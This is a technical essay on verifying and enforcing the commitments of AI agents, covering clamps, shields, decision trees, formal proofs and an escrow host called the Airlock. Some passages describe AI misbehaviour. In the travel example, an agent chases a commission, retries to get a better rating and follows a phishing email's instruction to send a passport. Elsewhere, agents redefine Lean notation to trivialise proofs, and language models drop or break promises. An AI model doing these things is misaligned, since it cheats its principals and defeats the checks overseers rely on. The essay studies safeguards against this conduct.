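Leskelä doubts that advanced agents will be able to verify one another's intentions. If training continues to produce capable but messy systems, they may be as opaque to each other as human brains are, and even a far more intelligent arbitrator might not understand them. No human could predict a salamander's next action from a snapshot of its brain. The nematode *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and researchers have mapped their connections, but we still mostly don't understand it.

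A reader of a later version of the post replied that the nematode is a poor comparison, because researchers have a map of its connections but not their strengths. A counterparty with a network's weights can run it on any input. The reader had once thought this ability hardly mattered, since an agent could always modify itself or build a successor. The reader now argued that, in at least some situations, verifying a network's behaviour is enough if the agent has committed in advance to using that network, for example through a blockchain.

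This reply is right that the counterparty doesn't need to understand the agent's intentions if the agent no longer makes the decision. But it depends on several premises that call for different kinds of trust, some in a mechanism and some in its surroundings. With a ballot box, for example, someone can come to trust the lock by examining it, but trusting officials to count only the ballots in that box is trust in its surroundings.

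The claims that a verifier can prove the property and that the verified network is the one controlling the lock are both about mechanisms. Today the proof requires a small network and a promise that can be written as a formula, so the reply doesn't yet answer Leskelä's doubts about large, messy agents. Connecting a small network to the lock is much easier. A counterparty with 1,000 at stake can accept a chance of about one in 1,500 that the network has been switched. Solberg calculates a far lower error bound for Sable's protocol, about one in 10³¹. Software bugs are a bigger risk.

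Whether the delegation is irrevocable depends partly on people. A blockchain makes it hard for one owner to take a decision back, but its users can agree to change the record. Ethereum's users did so in 2016 to reverse a theft of about 50 million dollars. A cloud company can shut down a machine, and a court can order it to. These risks hardly matter for a small debt, since nobody will change a blockchain's record over 100 dollars. They matter more when the owner is powerful enough to influence the people who can undo the delegation.

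The network's decision must also determine whether the agent keeps its promise. The network needs an input reporting that the goods have arrived. If the owner controls that input, the owner can report "not delivered" forever, and the network will withhold the money without violating the property. The shipping company could sign the delivery message instead, but the counterparty would then have to trust the company and its drivers, and nobody can put a figure like one in 10³¹ on the risk of bribery.

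Delegation also has a drawback for an honest owner. If the network turns out to pay forged invoices, the owner cannot correct or replace it until the lock expires. Short locks and small deposits limit the damage.

For payment on delivery, the owner could avoid this risk by attaching a simple rule to the deposit that releases the money when the shipping company confirms delivery. Delegating to a neural network is more useful when the decision takes judgement, such as how much to refund for damaged goods. But a promise to set a fair refund is much harder to write as a property than a promise to pay.

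## Agents built from parts that can be checked

The owner of a learned agent can avoid proving anything about its network by giving the promised decision to a simpler, symbolic part and leaving the rest of the agent learned. A symbolic part is an explicit rule that a person or program wrote, whereas training sets a network's weights. For example, a rule can release a deposit when the shipping company confirms delivery.

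### A clamp on the output

In the shared-stock example, the network demands d units and the agent has promised that d will never exceed 1.2. A verifier had to tune a slope or split the problem into cases to prove this. The agent could instead pass every demand through one line of code:

final demand = min(d, 1.2).

The smaller of two numbers never exceeds either of them, so the final demand is at most 1.2 whatever the network computes. This proof holds for a network of any size, and retraining or replacing the network doesn't affect it. The counterparty can check the proof without seeing any weights, and only has to make sure that every demand passes through the clamp.

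This clamp never reduces the agent's demand, because its network never outputs a demand above 1. If the network sometimes output 1.5, the clamp would remove 0.3 units, and the agent might have made plans that depended on them.

Even one line can contain a mistake. If the network's arithmetic overflows, d can become the special value "not a number". In Python, min(d, 1.2) then returns "not a number", while min(1.2, d) returns 1.2.

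Clamps suit promises that limit the agent's own output. If the limit is 30% of the stock, the clamp also needs a correct figure for the stock. The equivalent for the payment promise is a rule that pays every invoice of up to 100 dollars once the goods have arrived, without using the network's output.

### Commitments as records

Researchers in multi-agent systems, among them Munindar Singh, were writing commitments as explicit records long before most agents ran on neural networks. In the notation of *A First-Order Formalization of Commitments and Goals for Planning*, the record

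C(debtor, creditor, antecedent, consequent)

means that the debtor commits to the creditor to bring about the consequent if the antecedent holds. The payment promise becomes C(buyer, seller, goods delivered, invoice paid). Its life cycle has these main states:

| State | How the payment promise gets there |
|---|---|
| Conditional | The buyer makes the promise |
| Detached | The goods arrive, so payment is due |
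| Satisfied | The buyer pays |
| Violated | The buyer cancels after the goods have arrived |
| Expired | Delivery becomes impossible |
| Terminated | The buyer cancels before delivery, or the seller releases the buyer |

The parties can also suspend a commitment and reactivate it later. *Committment-Based Data-Aware Multi-Agent-Contexts Systems* (2014) adds operations that let the debtor delegate its duty to another agent and the creditor assign its claim.

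A commitment protocol specifies how each message changes these records. *Interaction-Oriented Software Engineering* (2012) explains that a commitment progresses through the parties' interactions, regardless of their internal reasoning. An observer who sees the messages can therefore check whether an agent has kept a promise. *Internalising Interaction Protocols as First-Class Programming Elements in Multi Agent Systems* (2017) points out that checking whether the agent intended to keep it would require access to the agent's inner workings.

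A model checker can examine such a protocol before anyone uses it, by exploring every state the protocol can reach and testing whether a formula holds in each. For the payment promise, it could look for a sequence of permitted messages that leaves the seller with neither the goods nor the money. The life cycle above allows such a sequence, because the promise is still conditional until the goods arrive, so the buyer can cancel while they are on the truck. Changing the antecedent to "goods shipped" prevents this.

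*Communicative commitments model checking and complexity* shows that checking takes time polynomial in the size of a model that lists every state. But designers usually describe each agent separately, and the number of combined states then grows exponentially with the number of agents. Ten agents with ten states each have ten billion combined states. The problem is PSPACE-complete for these compact descriptions, which makes it at least as hard as every problem in NP.

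The check also depends on how the designer models the agents. If the model assumes that the buyer pays whenever payment is due, the proof shows only that obedient agents get the right result. If the model lets the buyer do anything, the model checker will find that the buyer can refuse to pay, and can prove at most that the record will show a violation. When the buyer is a neural network, the seller can't learn from either result what the network will do. *A Coupled Operational Semantics for Goals and Commitments* argues that an agent's private goals and its public commitments should cohere. A programmer can write rules that link the two in a symbolic agent, but a network has no list of goals for such rules to use.

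Language models also make mistakes that explicit records can prevent. Normally only the creditor may release a debtor from a promise. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) tested whether language models respect this rule in group chats. Smaller models kept promises that the creditor had released, while larger models, and models that reasoned before answering, dropped promises when anyone directly told them they could. A seller's competitor could exploit this to talk an agent out of paying the seller. Nearly all the models also obeyed a bystander who reinstated a promise. Giving an agent the rule and letting it keep a ledger of its promises largely fixed the problem.

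*A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of language-model agents built around commitment records. Each record includes a start condition, a test for completion, permissions and a budget. Rules reject invalid steps, such as starting work on a request that nobody has accepted. The agents scored up to 18.7 points higher on tasks than agents using other ways of coordinating. But they shared a goal, and none gained by breaking a commitment.

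Commitment records mainly make promises easier to state formally. They also show who broke a promise, which helps if someone can impose a penalty. They do not by themselves make a breach less likely.

### Replacing the network with a decision tree

A designer who wants a proof about an agent's behaviour can replace its neural network with something easier to analyse, such as a decision tree. A decision tree consists of a series of questions, such as "Is the invoice above 50 dollars?", and each path through it ends in a leaf that specifies an action. A counterparty can prove that a tree never demands more than 1.2 units by checking the demand at every leaf.

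Training a good decision tree directly is difficult. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, which first trains a network and then trains a tree to imitate it.

1. The network plays the task, and VIPER records the situations it meets and the actions it chooses.
2. VIPER trains a tree on these examples. It gives more weight to situations where the worst action would cost a lot.
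3. The tree plays, and VIPER records which action the network would have chosen in each new situation.
4. VIPER adds these examples to the others, trains a new tree, and repeats. At the end it keeps the best tree.

The weighting lets a tree ignore situations where the choice hardly matters. For the video game Pong, VIPER produced a tree with 769 nodes that played perfectly, while a tree trained by imitation without weighting needed 7,967. Of the 769 nodes, 385 are leaves, so checking a property of one decision involves at most 385 cases, compared with up to 2³⁰⁰ for a network with 300 ReLUs. Bastani and colleagues also measured how far each of five game situations could change before the tree chose a different action, and each measurement took under three seconds. For a network playing the same game, the verifier Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the situations and did not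 finish the fifth within an hour.

They also tried to prove that a 31-node tree never loses at a simplified version of Pong. The tree had played 50 test games perfectly, but a solver found that if the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can swing back and forth and miss it. Because they could read the tree, the researchers found the bad decision and added one node to correct it. The solver then proved that the repaired tree never loses. Each check took under five seconds.

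Trees can perform worse than the networks they copy. On a simulated running robot, a tree with 9,757 nodes scored 4,014 against the network's 4,189, a loss of about 4%. *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that VIPER does not scale well to tasks with many inputs or continuous actions. *Making Teams and Influencing Agents* (2025) says that multiple agents lose some of their coordination when a separate tree is made for each one.

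Imitating a network isn't always the best way to get a small policy, either. *SPOT* (2025) cites evidence that when a shallow tree is the best policy for a task, optimising the tree directly can beat copying a network. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds of small program and found that none offered the best trade-off between performance and readability on every task.

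The replacement can also be a tiny network. In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, Gross (2026) had language models write all the weights of small networks without training. A model checker then computed the exact probability that each network would meet a stated requirement. In all 18 runs, on three simulated tasks, the first network written achieved the highest probability possible for any policy. These results required a complete model of each task, including the probability of every possible next state.

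A small policy is easier to verify than a large network, and its owner has less to lose by showing it to a counterparty than by showing the large network's weights. The agent must still act on the policy that was checked.

### Programs that come with a proof

A language model can also write the promised decision as an ordinary program and prove that the program is correct. The model does this in advance, and only the program acts when payment is due. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner mention formal verification as one advantage of agents that submit code for each other to read.

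Tools that support such proofs include Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier; Verus, which checks Rust programs; and Lean, the proof assistant that TorchLean uses. *A benchmark for vericoding* (September 2025) gave language models formal specifications and asked for code with a proof. The models succeeded on 82.2% of tasks in Dafny, 44.2% in Verus and 26.8% in Lean.

Language models have also become much better at completing proofs for existing programs. DafnyBench is a set of 782 Dafny programs with missing proof hints. The best result on it rose from about 68% in the original study to about 89% for the best single model in the September 2025 study, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026). By June 2026, *AxDafny* (2026) reached 92.7%.

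The benchmark *VeriContest* (2026) covers harder Rust problems from programming contests. In May 2026, GPT-5.5 wrote correct code for 97.5% of them but correct proofs for only 13.8%. When it had to write the specification, the code and the proof, it succeeded on 6.8%.

Five months later, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, reported proofs for all 1,007 problems in an extended version of the benchmark. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 the code and specifications, translated into Lean, and let it revise each proof after seeing Lean's error messages. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20. Tools and repeated attempts explain part of the improvement over the May results. But when the researchers gave the same model the original Verus task with up to ten attempts, it solved 49 of the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs. Anyone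 can recheck the Lean proofs from the files alone, so a counterparty doesn't have to trust the model that wrote them.

Proofs are now easy to produce, but a specification can still be wrong or nearly empty. If it requires only that a payment be at least zero, a program that always pays zero will pass. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reran a published method with Claude Opus 4.7 on 164 simple programming tasks. The Dafny verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those stated no condition on their results. Dafny had proved, for example, that these programs would finish running, but not that their answers were correct. The method was not designed to prove more, and Vempaty and colleagues blame the way researchers report success.

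The same researchers also tested their own stricter system, in which every proof must refer to a separate specification. Between 11% and 15% of its verified programs still failed hidden tests. In another audit, *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), Claude Code with Opus 4.6 certified 148 of 161 tasks, but only 56 of the results were acceptable from start to finish.

*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) explains that no tool can automatically settle whether a formal specification matches what the user meant, because only the user knows that. A tool can still help people notice errors. In *claimcheck* (Amster and Baker, 2026), one language model translates a formal specification back into English without seeing the original request, and a second model compares the translation with the request. Two trading agents could each run this check before agreeing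 to a specification. Each would then at least know what it was accepting, even if they had meant different things at first.

A specification can also be correct but leave something out. In *From Language Models to Control Policies*, Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026) had language models write 174 programs to control a steel mill, which flattens a slab in several passes. Before each step, the simulator clipped the program's action to the allowed range. A solver proved that none of the programs ever rolls the slab too thin, exceeds the limit on a single pass, or outputs a negative reduction.

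The best program nevertheless got stuck in 5 of 42 unfamiliar situations. In one, it had to remove another 3.400015 millimetres but could remove at most 3.4 in one pass, so it skipped its finishing step and requested a reduction of 0.5 millimetres. The simulator ignores anything below 1 millimetre, so nothing changed and the program repeated the request until time ran out. The program still satisfied all three safety properties. A buyer that never overpays or pays twice could likewise fail to pay at all, unless the specification also requires payment by a deadline.

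The audit tool also had errors. At first it gave invalid proofs of a further property for 63 programs because it kept old values for code it could not translate. Siboni and colleagues fixed this before reporting their results, but a counterparty would want proofs that a separate program can check.

The best program scored 31% higher than a simple hand-written controller on a grid of 81 test cases. The researchers did not compare it with a neural network, so the study doesn't show how much performance an agent would lose without one. The loss should be close to zero for paying invoices, but it is likely to be larger for decisions that rely on photographs or free text, because people find it hard to reduce those decisions to rules.

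### Shields

A shield leaves the network in charge and blocks only actions that are too risky. A clamp looks at one output, while a shield also considers what could happen later. To compute one, a designer needs a safety property and a model of the environment that gives the probability of each next state after each action. The computation assigns every state a risk:

risk(state) = 1 if the promise is already broken there; otherwise, the smallest value over all actions of the average risk of the next state.

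Suppose an agent has 120 dollars and must pay a 100-dollar invoice at the end of tomorrow. Today and tomorrow it can either wait or make one trade, which gains 20 dollars with probability 90% and loses 20 with probability 10%. Working backwards from the deadline gives these risks:

| Day | Balance | Risk if it trades | Risk if it waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomorrow | 120 or 140 | 0 | 0 |
| Tomorrow | 100 | 10% | 0 |
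| Today | 120 | 0 | 0 |

Trading today is safe because the agent can still wait tomorrow if it loses. The shield blocks a trade only if the balance is 100 dollars tomorrow. That trade would have earned 16 dollars on average, and an agent that trades today has a 10% chance of reaching that balance, so the shield costs it 1.60 dollars on average.

A counterparty may accept a small risk. If the promise may fail once in 1,000 cases, the shield can let the agent make the dangerous trade 10% of the time, since 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) tracks the remaining risk as a "violation budget". It proves that every policy within the budget keeps the promise with the required probability. It also proves that, under mild assumptions, an exactly computed shield allows every policy that is safe in the model.

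The guarantee fails if the model is wrong. If a losing trade can actually cost 40 dollars, the shield will still let an agent with 120 dollars trade tomorrow. One time in ten, the agent will then be unable to pay.

Estimating the model from data introduces a similar risk. If the true loss rate is 10%, 20 sample trades have a 12% chance of including no losses. A shield that uses the resulting estimate of zero never blocks trading. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues instead compute a range for each probability and assume the worst value in it. After 20 trades without a loss, a 95% range for the loss rate extends to about 17%. The upper end drops below 5% after 72 such trades. No number of samples can rule out an unseen outcome, such as the 40-dollar loss, unless the designer assumes a minimum probability for every possible outcome.

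They compared both approaches on simulated tasks, including a version of Pac-Man, with between 10 and 20,000 samples of each action in each state. Shields built on simple estimates often earned high rewards but frequently broke the safety limit with few samples. The cautious shields stayed within the limit but earned less until they had more data. With very few samples, the ranges were sometimes too wide to build a cautious shield.

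Another agent is especially hard to model because it can change its behaviour. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a task in which the shield treats the other player as an adversary that may make any legal move. The shield works against every strategy the model allows, but it blocks some actions that would be fine with a friendly partner.

Some methods do without a complete model by using another learned network to estimate risk. Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, train one to estimate whether a whole sequence of actions will finish safely, and report much safer training without a loss in task performance. *ProSh* (2025) gives formal guarantees that depend on the accuracy of its learned estimator. A counterparty that relies on such a shield still needs evidence about a network, because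 the shield itself depends on one.

Performance also depends on what the shield does after blocking an action. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, note that many shields choose a random safe action or switch to a fixed backup controller, without considering how the choice affects later performance. Their shield uses a model of the environment to predict a few steps ahead before choosing. In small grid worlds, this was sometimes enough to find the best route.

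With a shield, the network can be any size and the counterparty does not need to see its weights. However, both agents must agree on a model of the environment that is small enough to analyse, and the shield must stay between the network and its actions for as long as the promise lasts. Shields of this kind cannot enforce "I will pay eventually", because at every moment the agent could still pay later. If the promise has a deadline, the shield can block every action except payment at the last moment.

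### Perception

Rules need inputs such as "delivered", "100 dollars in the account" or "40% damaged". When a neural network produces these inputs from photographs or messages, a proof about the rules doesn't cover the network's mistakes. VIPER's decision tree for Pong received seven numbers describing the ball and the paddle, which other software had extracted from the screen. The proofs about the tree don't show that these numbers match the picture. Bastani and colleagues consider using such inputs reasonable, since most verification needs a model stated in these terms anyway.

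Suppose a seller promises to refund the damaged share of the price. A network estimates that share from a photograph, and a short program multiplies it by the price. A Lean proof shows that the program always multiplies correctly. But if the network's owner has trained it to report 10% when the true damage is 40%, the buyer of a 100-dollar item gets 10 dollars instead of 40, even though the program meets its specification. A shield or a commitment record that relied on the same estimate would not help.

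An agent can also break a promise by mistake. If the network misreads one photograph in 100 and each misreading breaks the promise, p is 1%, which is five times the limit of one in 500 for a counterparty with 1,000 at stake.

The promise that d will never exceed 1.2 avoids the problem, because the clamp needs no information about the world. When a promise does need such information, the two agents can agree in advance on one perception network and fix its weights with a hash. Neither can then substitute a biased network without being detected, but both still have to know how accurate the chosen one is. With 1,000 at stake, measuring this would again take about 1,500 trials without a mistake, and the photographs would have to resemble those a dishonest buyer might later submit.

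## Checking each action instead of the agent

A shield computes which actions are safe, but the agent could instead have to prove, before each action, that the action is consistent with its promise. A simple program would check the proof before the action was carried out.

### Proof-carrying code

Computer scientists first divided the work this way to run software from untrusted sources. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) applied the idea to small programs that filter network traffic inside an operating system, and *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) set out the general method. The recipient publishes a safety policy, for example that a program may read only certain parts of memory. The producer sends the program with a proof that it follows the policy. The recipient works out from the program what the proof has to show, then checks the proof. If somebody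 tampers with the program or the proof in transit, the check usually fails, and if it succeeds, the altered program still follows the policy. Once the check succeeds, the program can run any number of times without further checks, and the recipient doesn't have to trust whoever wrote it.

### How a proof-carrying contract works

A traffic filter is short enough for one proof to cover everything it might do. Nobody can yet produce such a proof for an agent that runs on a large language model. Ciliberto and colleagues therefore require a separate proof for each action and do not examine the model that produced it.

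Their system has a client, who wants something done, and a contractor, whose agent does it. The two sign a contract written in a formal language. Its clauses are conditions that must hold at every moment, such as a spending limit, and its goal is the result the client will pay for. The contract also lists the tools the agent may use and specifies what happens if the agent misses the deadline.

The agent runs inside a host called the Airlock. The host's software is public, and both parties use attestation to confirm that the host is running it. The Airlock holds the client's payment in escrow, so neither party can take the money until the release conditions are met. It also holds the passwords, payment credentials and documents that the job requires. The agent can't pay anyone or send anything itself. It has to ask the Airlock to use a tool, and each request goes through four steps.

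1. The Airlock shows the agent the part of the current records that the contract allows it to see.
2. The agent requests an action, such as booking a room for up to 900 euros, and attaches a proof.
3. The Airlock works out the statement that the proof must establish.
4. If the proof is correct, the Airlock carries out the action. Otherwise nothing happens, and the agent gets an error message and can try again.

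The Airlock derives the statement from the clauses and from a model of the tool. The model describes everything that could happen while the tool is in use, including failed payments, slow replies and changes that the agent did not cause. The agent has to prove that

for every state s that fits what the agent can see and satisfies the clauses, and every state s′ that could occur during the action if it starts in s, s′ satisfies the clauses.

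At least one such s′ must also exist. Otherwise an action that the model does not cover would pass, because a statement about every outcome is automatically true when there are no outcomes.

For a spending limit, the proof is simple arithmetic. If the agent has already committed b euros out of 2,000 and wants to spend up to q more, it must prove that

b + q ≤ 2,000.

The Airlock adds q to its records before it sends the payment instruction. If it waited for the receipt, the agent could order two payments of 1,200 euros before either receipt arrived.

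The situation can change while the agent is writing a proof, so the Airlock also checks on the contract at intervals and can act on its own. Suppose an agent runs computing jobs that cost 2 euros a minute, on a budget of 1,000 euros, and stopping them takes ten minutes. If the Airlock checks every five minutes, it must stop the jobs when it finds a bill above 970 euros, because waiting for the next check and then stopping them could add another 30 euros. Each proof must allow for the changes that a certain number of these checks could bring. If more checks than that happen before the action starts, the agent needs a new proof.

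### A travel contract

Ciliberto and colleagues illustrate the system with a family whose agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and obtain a visa.

| Part of the contract | What the parties agree |
|---|---|
| Budget | The agent commits at most 2,000 euros, including fees |
| Passport | Only the consulate may receive it |
| Hotels | The agent books only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10 |
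| Goal | Confirmed bookings for all three nights and a granted visa |
| Payment | The Airlock holds 300 euros and releases them to the agency when the agent proves the goal |
| Refund | The family gets the 300 euros back if the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass |

An AI model rates the hotels from photographs and reviews. Both parties choose the model and its prompt when they sign.

In the imagined session, the agency's agent tries to book the Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission. The Airlock rejects the request because the hotel has no rating. The agent requests a rating and gets a 5. It asks again to try to get a higher one, but the Airlock returns the recorded 5. No valid proof can show that this booking satisfies the clauses, so the agent instead books the Hotel Aurora, which has a rating of 8, for 900 euros.

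The agent then reads an e-mail, supposedly from the visa office, with instructions to send the passport to an unfamiliar address. The agent tries to comply, but the Airlock rejects the request because the address does not belong to the consulate. The agent can't paste the passport into an ordinary message either, because it never sees the contents. The Airlock only checks proofs and does not detect the conflict of interest or the fraudulent e-mail.

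When the agent claims its payment while the visa is still pending, the claim fails, so the agency can't collect for unfinished work. Once the agent has booked all three nights and the consulate has granted the visa, the agent can prove the goal. The Airlock then releases the 300 euros without asking the family, so the family can't withhold the payment.

### Why the guarantee covers any agent

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the clauses hold at every moment from the start of the contract until it closes. The Airlock starts the contract only in a state that satisfies the clauses. After that, everything happens either during one of the Airlock's own checks or during an action with an accepted proof, and neither can break a clause. No sequence of requests, however long or cunning, can therefore lead to a breach. The argument assumes that

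- the proof checker accepts only correct proofs,
- the tool models cover everything that can really happen,
- the Airlock's own interventions preserve the clauses, and
- the Airlock runs as designed.

This result is about the Airlock's records. It extends to real money and documents under three more assumptions: the records describe the world correctly, the clauses rule out everything the parties want to prevent, and the agent can affect the protected money, documents and records only through its requests. The parties then don't need to assume anything about the agent itself, even if it has a trillion parameters or works for a criminal.

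They also prove that the contract can end in only three ways: it never starts because the escrow or something else was missing, it settles after the agent proves the goal, or the Airlock terminates it under the agreed conditions, for instance with a refund. If the contract has a deadline, settlement or termination begins by then. The researchers provide a version of the proofs that Lean can check.

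These clauses don't guarantee that the family gets its trip, since an agent that does nothing satisfies all of them. An agent that booked two nights and then stopped would also satisfy them. The family would get its 300 euros back but might have to pay for rooms it can't use. Another clause could prevent this by allowing only bookings with free cancellation until the trip is complete.

### What the parties still have to trust

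Proof-carrying contracts remove the need to trust the agent, but users must still trust several other things, including the link between the checker and the statement it checks. Lean lets users define their own notation, so an agent that could change the notation might turn the required statement into a trivial one. Ciliberto and colleagues note that AI agents have already done this on a system for submitting Lean proofs. They recommend building the statement directly in Lean's internal language, where the agent can't redefine anything.

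The host is a bigger concern. The researchers write that anyone may host an Airlock, because the parties check the software rather than the operator. That seems too optimistic given the physical attacks on attestation that other researchers disclosed in 2025. Few travel agencies would tamper with a processor to gain 300 euros, but a family would still be unwise to let the agency host the contract.

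Other assumptions depend on outside companies. A hotel can send a genuine confirmation and later cancel the room, and a payment provider can charge more than the limit it was given. The researchers suggest that before signing, the parties list these assumptions, the evidence for each, and who is responsible if the assumption fails. The clauses can also miss what the parties meant, for example by requiring a flight and a hotel without requiring their dates to match.

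If the checker, the host, the tool models and the clauses are equally likely to fail, each must have less than about a one in 2,000 chance of failing for a counterparty with 1,000 at stake. The theorem holds for every agent, but a more capable agent is more likely to find a mistake in one of the theorem's assumptions.

The paper leaves later work to test whether contracts capture what people want, whether agents can find proofs before they expire, and what the arrangement costs. An Airlock that rejected every request would never allow an unsafe action, so a fair test must also count completed jobs. The paper covers only one agent under one contract, and leaves agents that share resources or hire subcontractors to a second paper. It therefore doesn't yet address two agents that must act at the same time and will each cooperate only if the other does.

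### How far AI lowers the cost

Formal proofs used to take experts so long to write that proving every purchase separately would have been impractical. At the median time and cost of Claude Opus 5.5's proofs for programming contest problems, the proofs for a job with ten actions would now take about half an hour and cost about $12. That is affordable for a job with a 300-euro fee but not for a two-dollar purchase. Many of the proofs in the travel contract should cost far less, because they involve only arithmetic or a short list of cases, which Lean can handle automatically.

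Proofs get harder when an action's safety depends on hidden information or on many possible reactions. No general method can decide every statement a contract might require. Time is also a limit, since a proof that takes three minutes is useless if it expires after ten seconds.

Even with better provers, someone must still model each tool, such as the payment service, and make sure that the real tool follows the model. Ciliberto and colleagues propose reusable modules, so that one verified payment module could serve many contracts with different budgets. Developers who combine modules must check that they don't interfere with each other, for instance when a merchant charges for an earlier purchase while a booking is in progress. AI can help write these models, but it cannot prove that a hotel will keep its rooms available.

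### Policy engines and smart contracts

A policy engine applies fixed rules to each action an agent requests, and the agent doesn't have to prove anything. Somebody must choose rules that prevent every breach, and these often block safe actions too. For example, a limit of 600 euros a night keeps three nights within a budget of 2,000 euros, but it also rejects one night at 900 euros followed by two at 500, which would cost 1,900. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the Airlock's requirement is never stricter than a safe rule based on the same information.

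Their example makes policy engines look worse than they are. An engine could keep a running total and allow any payment with b + q ≤ 2,000, which is the same condition the agent would have to prove. For budgets, approved recipients and minimum ratings, a policy engine is probably the better choice. Proofs are more useful when no simple rule can determine whether an action is safe. For example, an agent may want to install a new trading program that must never exceed a loss limit. No program can correctly determine whether any given trading program will stay within the limit, but the agent may be able to prove it for the one it wrote.

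A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that can hold money and release it under fixed conditions. Many computers run the same program, so no single host can change the result. This makes smart contracts suitable for escrow between strangers, but they directly control only what is on the blockchain. An ordinary smart contract can't keep a passport secret, and it has no information about whether a hotel room exists unless somebody supplies it. The Airlock could use a blockchain for payments and handle the documents and bookings itself.

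*Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) warns that blockchains also have strategic intermediaries, who decide the order of transactions and can often read them first and insert their own. Suppose an agent commits to buying a token at any price up to 105 dollars while the market price is 100. An intermediary can buy the token for 100 and sell it to the agent for 105, so the agent loses 5 dollars because of its commitment. Agents can also feed false information into a contract, or propose terms that give themselves nearly all the gains.

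Many of these systems punish breaches instead of preventing them. Sun and colleagues point out that this works badly when a breach can bring an unusually large gain, and they cite a $20 million loss from commitments with lopsided payoffs.

### Faulty code and faulty specifications

The 2016 theft that Ethereum's users reversed exploited a bug in the DAO, an investment fund that ran as a smart contract. The contract paid each withdrawal before reducing the member's recorded balance. An attacker's program responded to each payment by requesting the same withdrawal again, while the old balance was still on record. An attempt to prove that no member could withdraw more than their balance would have failed, and could have exposed the bug. The Airlock avoids this mistake by recording each payment before sending it.

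Terra's collapse in 2022 wiped out about 45 billion dollars of market value in under a week, although its code worked as designed. Its designers tried to keep its currency, UST, at one dollar by always letting holders exchange one UST for a dollar's worth of newly created LUNA, a second currency. Exchanging one UST created 0.01 LUNA when LUNA traded at 100 dollars, but 100 LUNA when it traded at one cent. As confidence fell, holders rushed to exchange their UST, and the new supply of LUNA pushed LUNA's price down further. A verifier could have proved that the program always issued the right amount of LUNA. But the value of UST depended on people's willingness to buy LUNA, and no proof about the code could guarantee that.

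### What enforceable commitments achieve

Several experiments assume perfect enforcement and test how agents use it. In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025), each agent proposed its next action, saw all the proposals, and then decided whether to commit. If every agent committed, the simulated environment carried out the proposals. Otherwise, each agent was free to choose any action.

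In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents trained this way learned to propose cooperation and commit to it. They defected whenever there was no agreement, and rejected proposals in which they would cooperate while the other agent defected. Agents trained separately, without commitments, ended up defecting against each other.

Commitments over several rounds helped even in a game where no single round offered a mutually beneficial deal. If exactly one player gave way, it lost 1 and the other gained 2; otherwise both got 0. The agents learned to take turns, which earned each a net 1 every two rounds. In another game, up to ten agents could pay into a common fund, and they accepted over 99% of joint proposals. However, an extra training term penalised proposals that would leave any agent worse off than no agreement, so self-interest alone may not have produced this result.

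A contract can also change the payoffs and leave the agents free to choose their actions. *Get It in Writing* (2022) describes a contract for the Prisoner's Dilemma under which a defector pays 1.5 to a cooperator. With the payoffs used earlier, an agent that defects against a cooperator gets 4 − 1.5 = 2.5, which is less than the 3 it would get by cooperating. An agent that cooperates with a defector gets 0 + 1.5 = 1.5, which is more than the 1 it would get by defecting. Each agent therefore does better by cooperating whatever the other does, and the contract only has to enforce the payment.

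The paper reports nearly optimal results in several simulated tasks. But when Zhu and colleagues tested a method of this kind on their Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents ended up in mutual defection, which they attribute to the lack of a hand-picked set of contracts. According to *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023), contracts about actions give assurance about behaviour, but an agent may have to specify which contracts it would accept for every joint action in every situation.

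*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) lets language models write their own contracts. Two players cross a board by using up coloured chips, and each may need chips that only the other has. A player that reaches the goal gets 20 points plus 5 for each chip it has left. On some boards, one player can finish alone with 70 points, while the other gets nothing without help. If the stronger player uses its chips for two of the other's moves, it loses 10 points. A contract that gives it 15 points in return leaves it with 75, and the weaker player finishes with 65 instead of 0.

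Some contracts became code that ran automatically. For others, a separate language model read the negotiation and decided what the contract covered. The researchers found that such contracts can improve cooperation more than ordinary trading does. The six models they tested, including GPT-4.1 and Haiku 4.5, were well behind the best models of 2026, and each played only against a copy of itself.

*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) found that, without enforcement, language models often broke their agreements when it was convenient. Forbidding breaches or telling the agents they would deal with each other again reduced the problem, but often made the outcomes much less valuable. The agents also negotiated badly, leaving out useful conditions and reaching contracts worth less than those of a simple program that made gradual concessions. Enforcement would make such agents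 keep their contracts, but it would not improve the terms.

### Promises that are hard to enforce

A contractor can try to break its promise outside the Airlock, for example by running a second agent elsewhere. This fails if the Airlock holds the only credentials for the account. The same protection works for other things that one host can control exclusively, such as encryption keys. It can't stop an owner from entering its own bid in an auction, though the Airlock could hold a deposit that the owner forfeits if anyone detects the bid.

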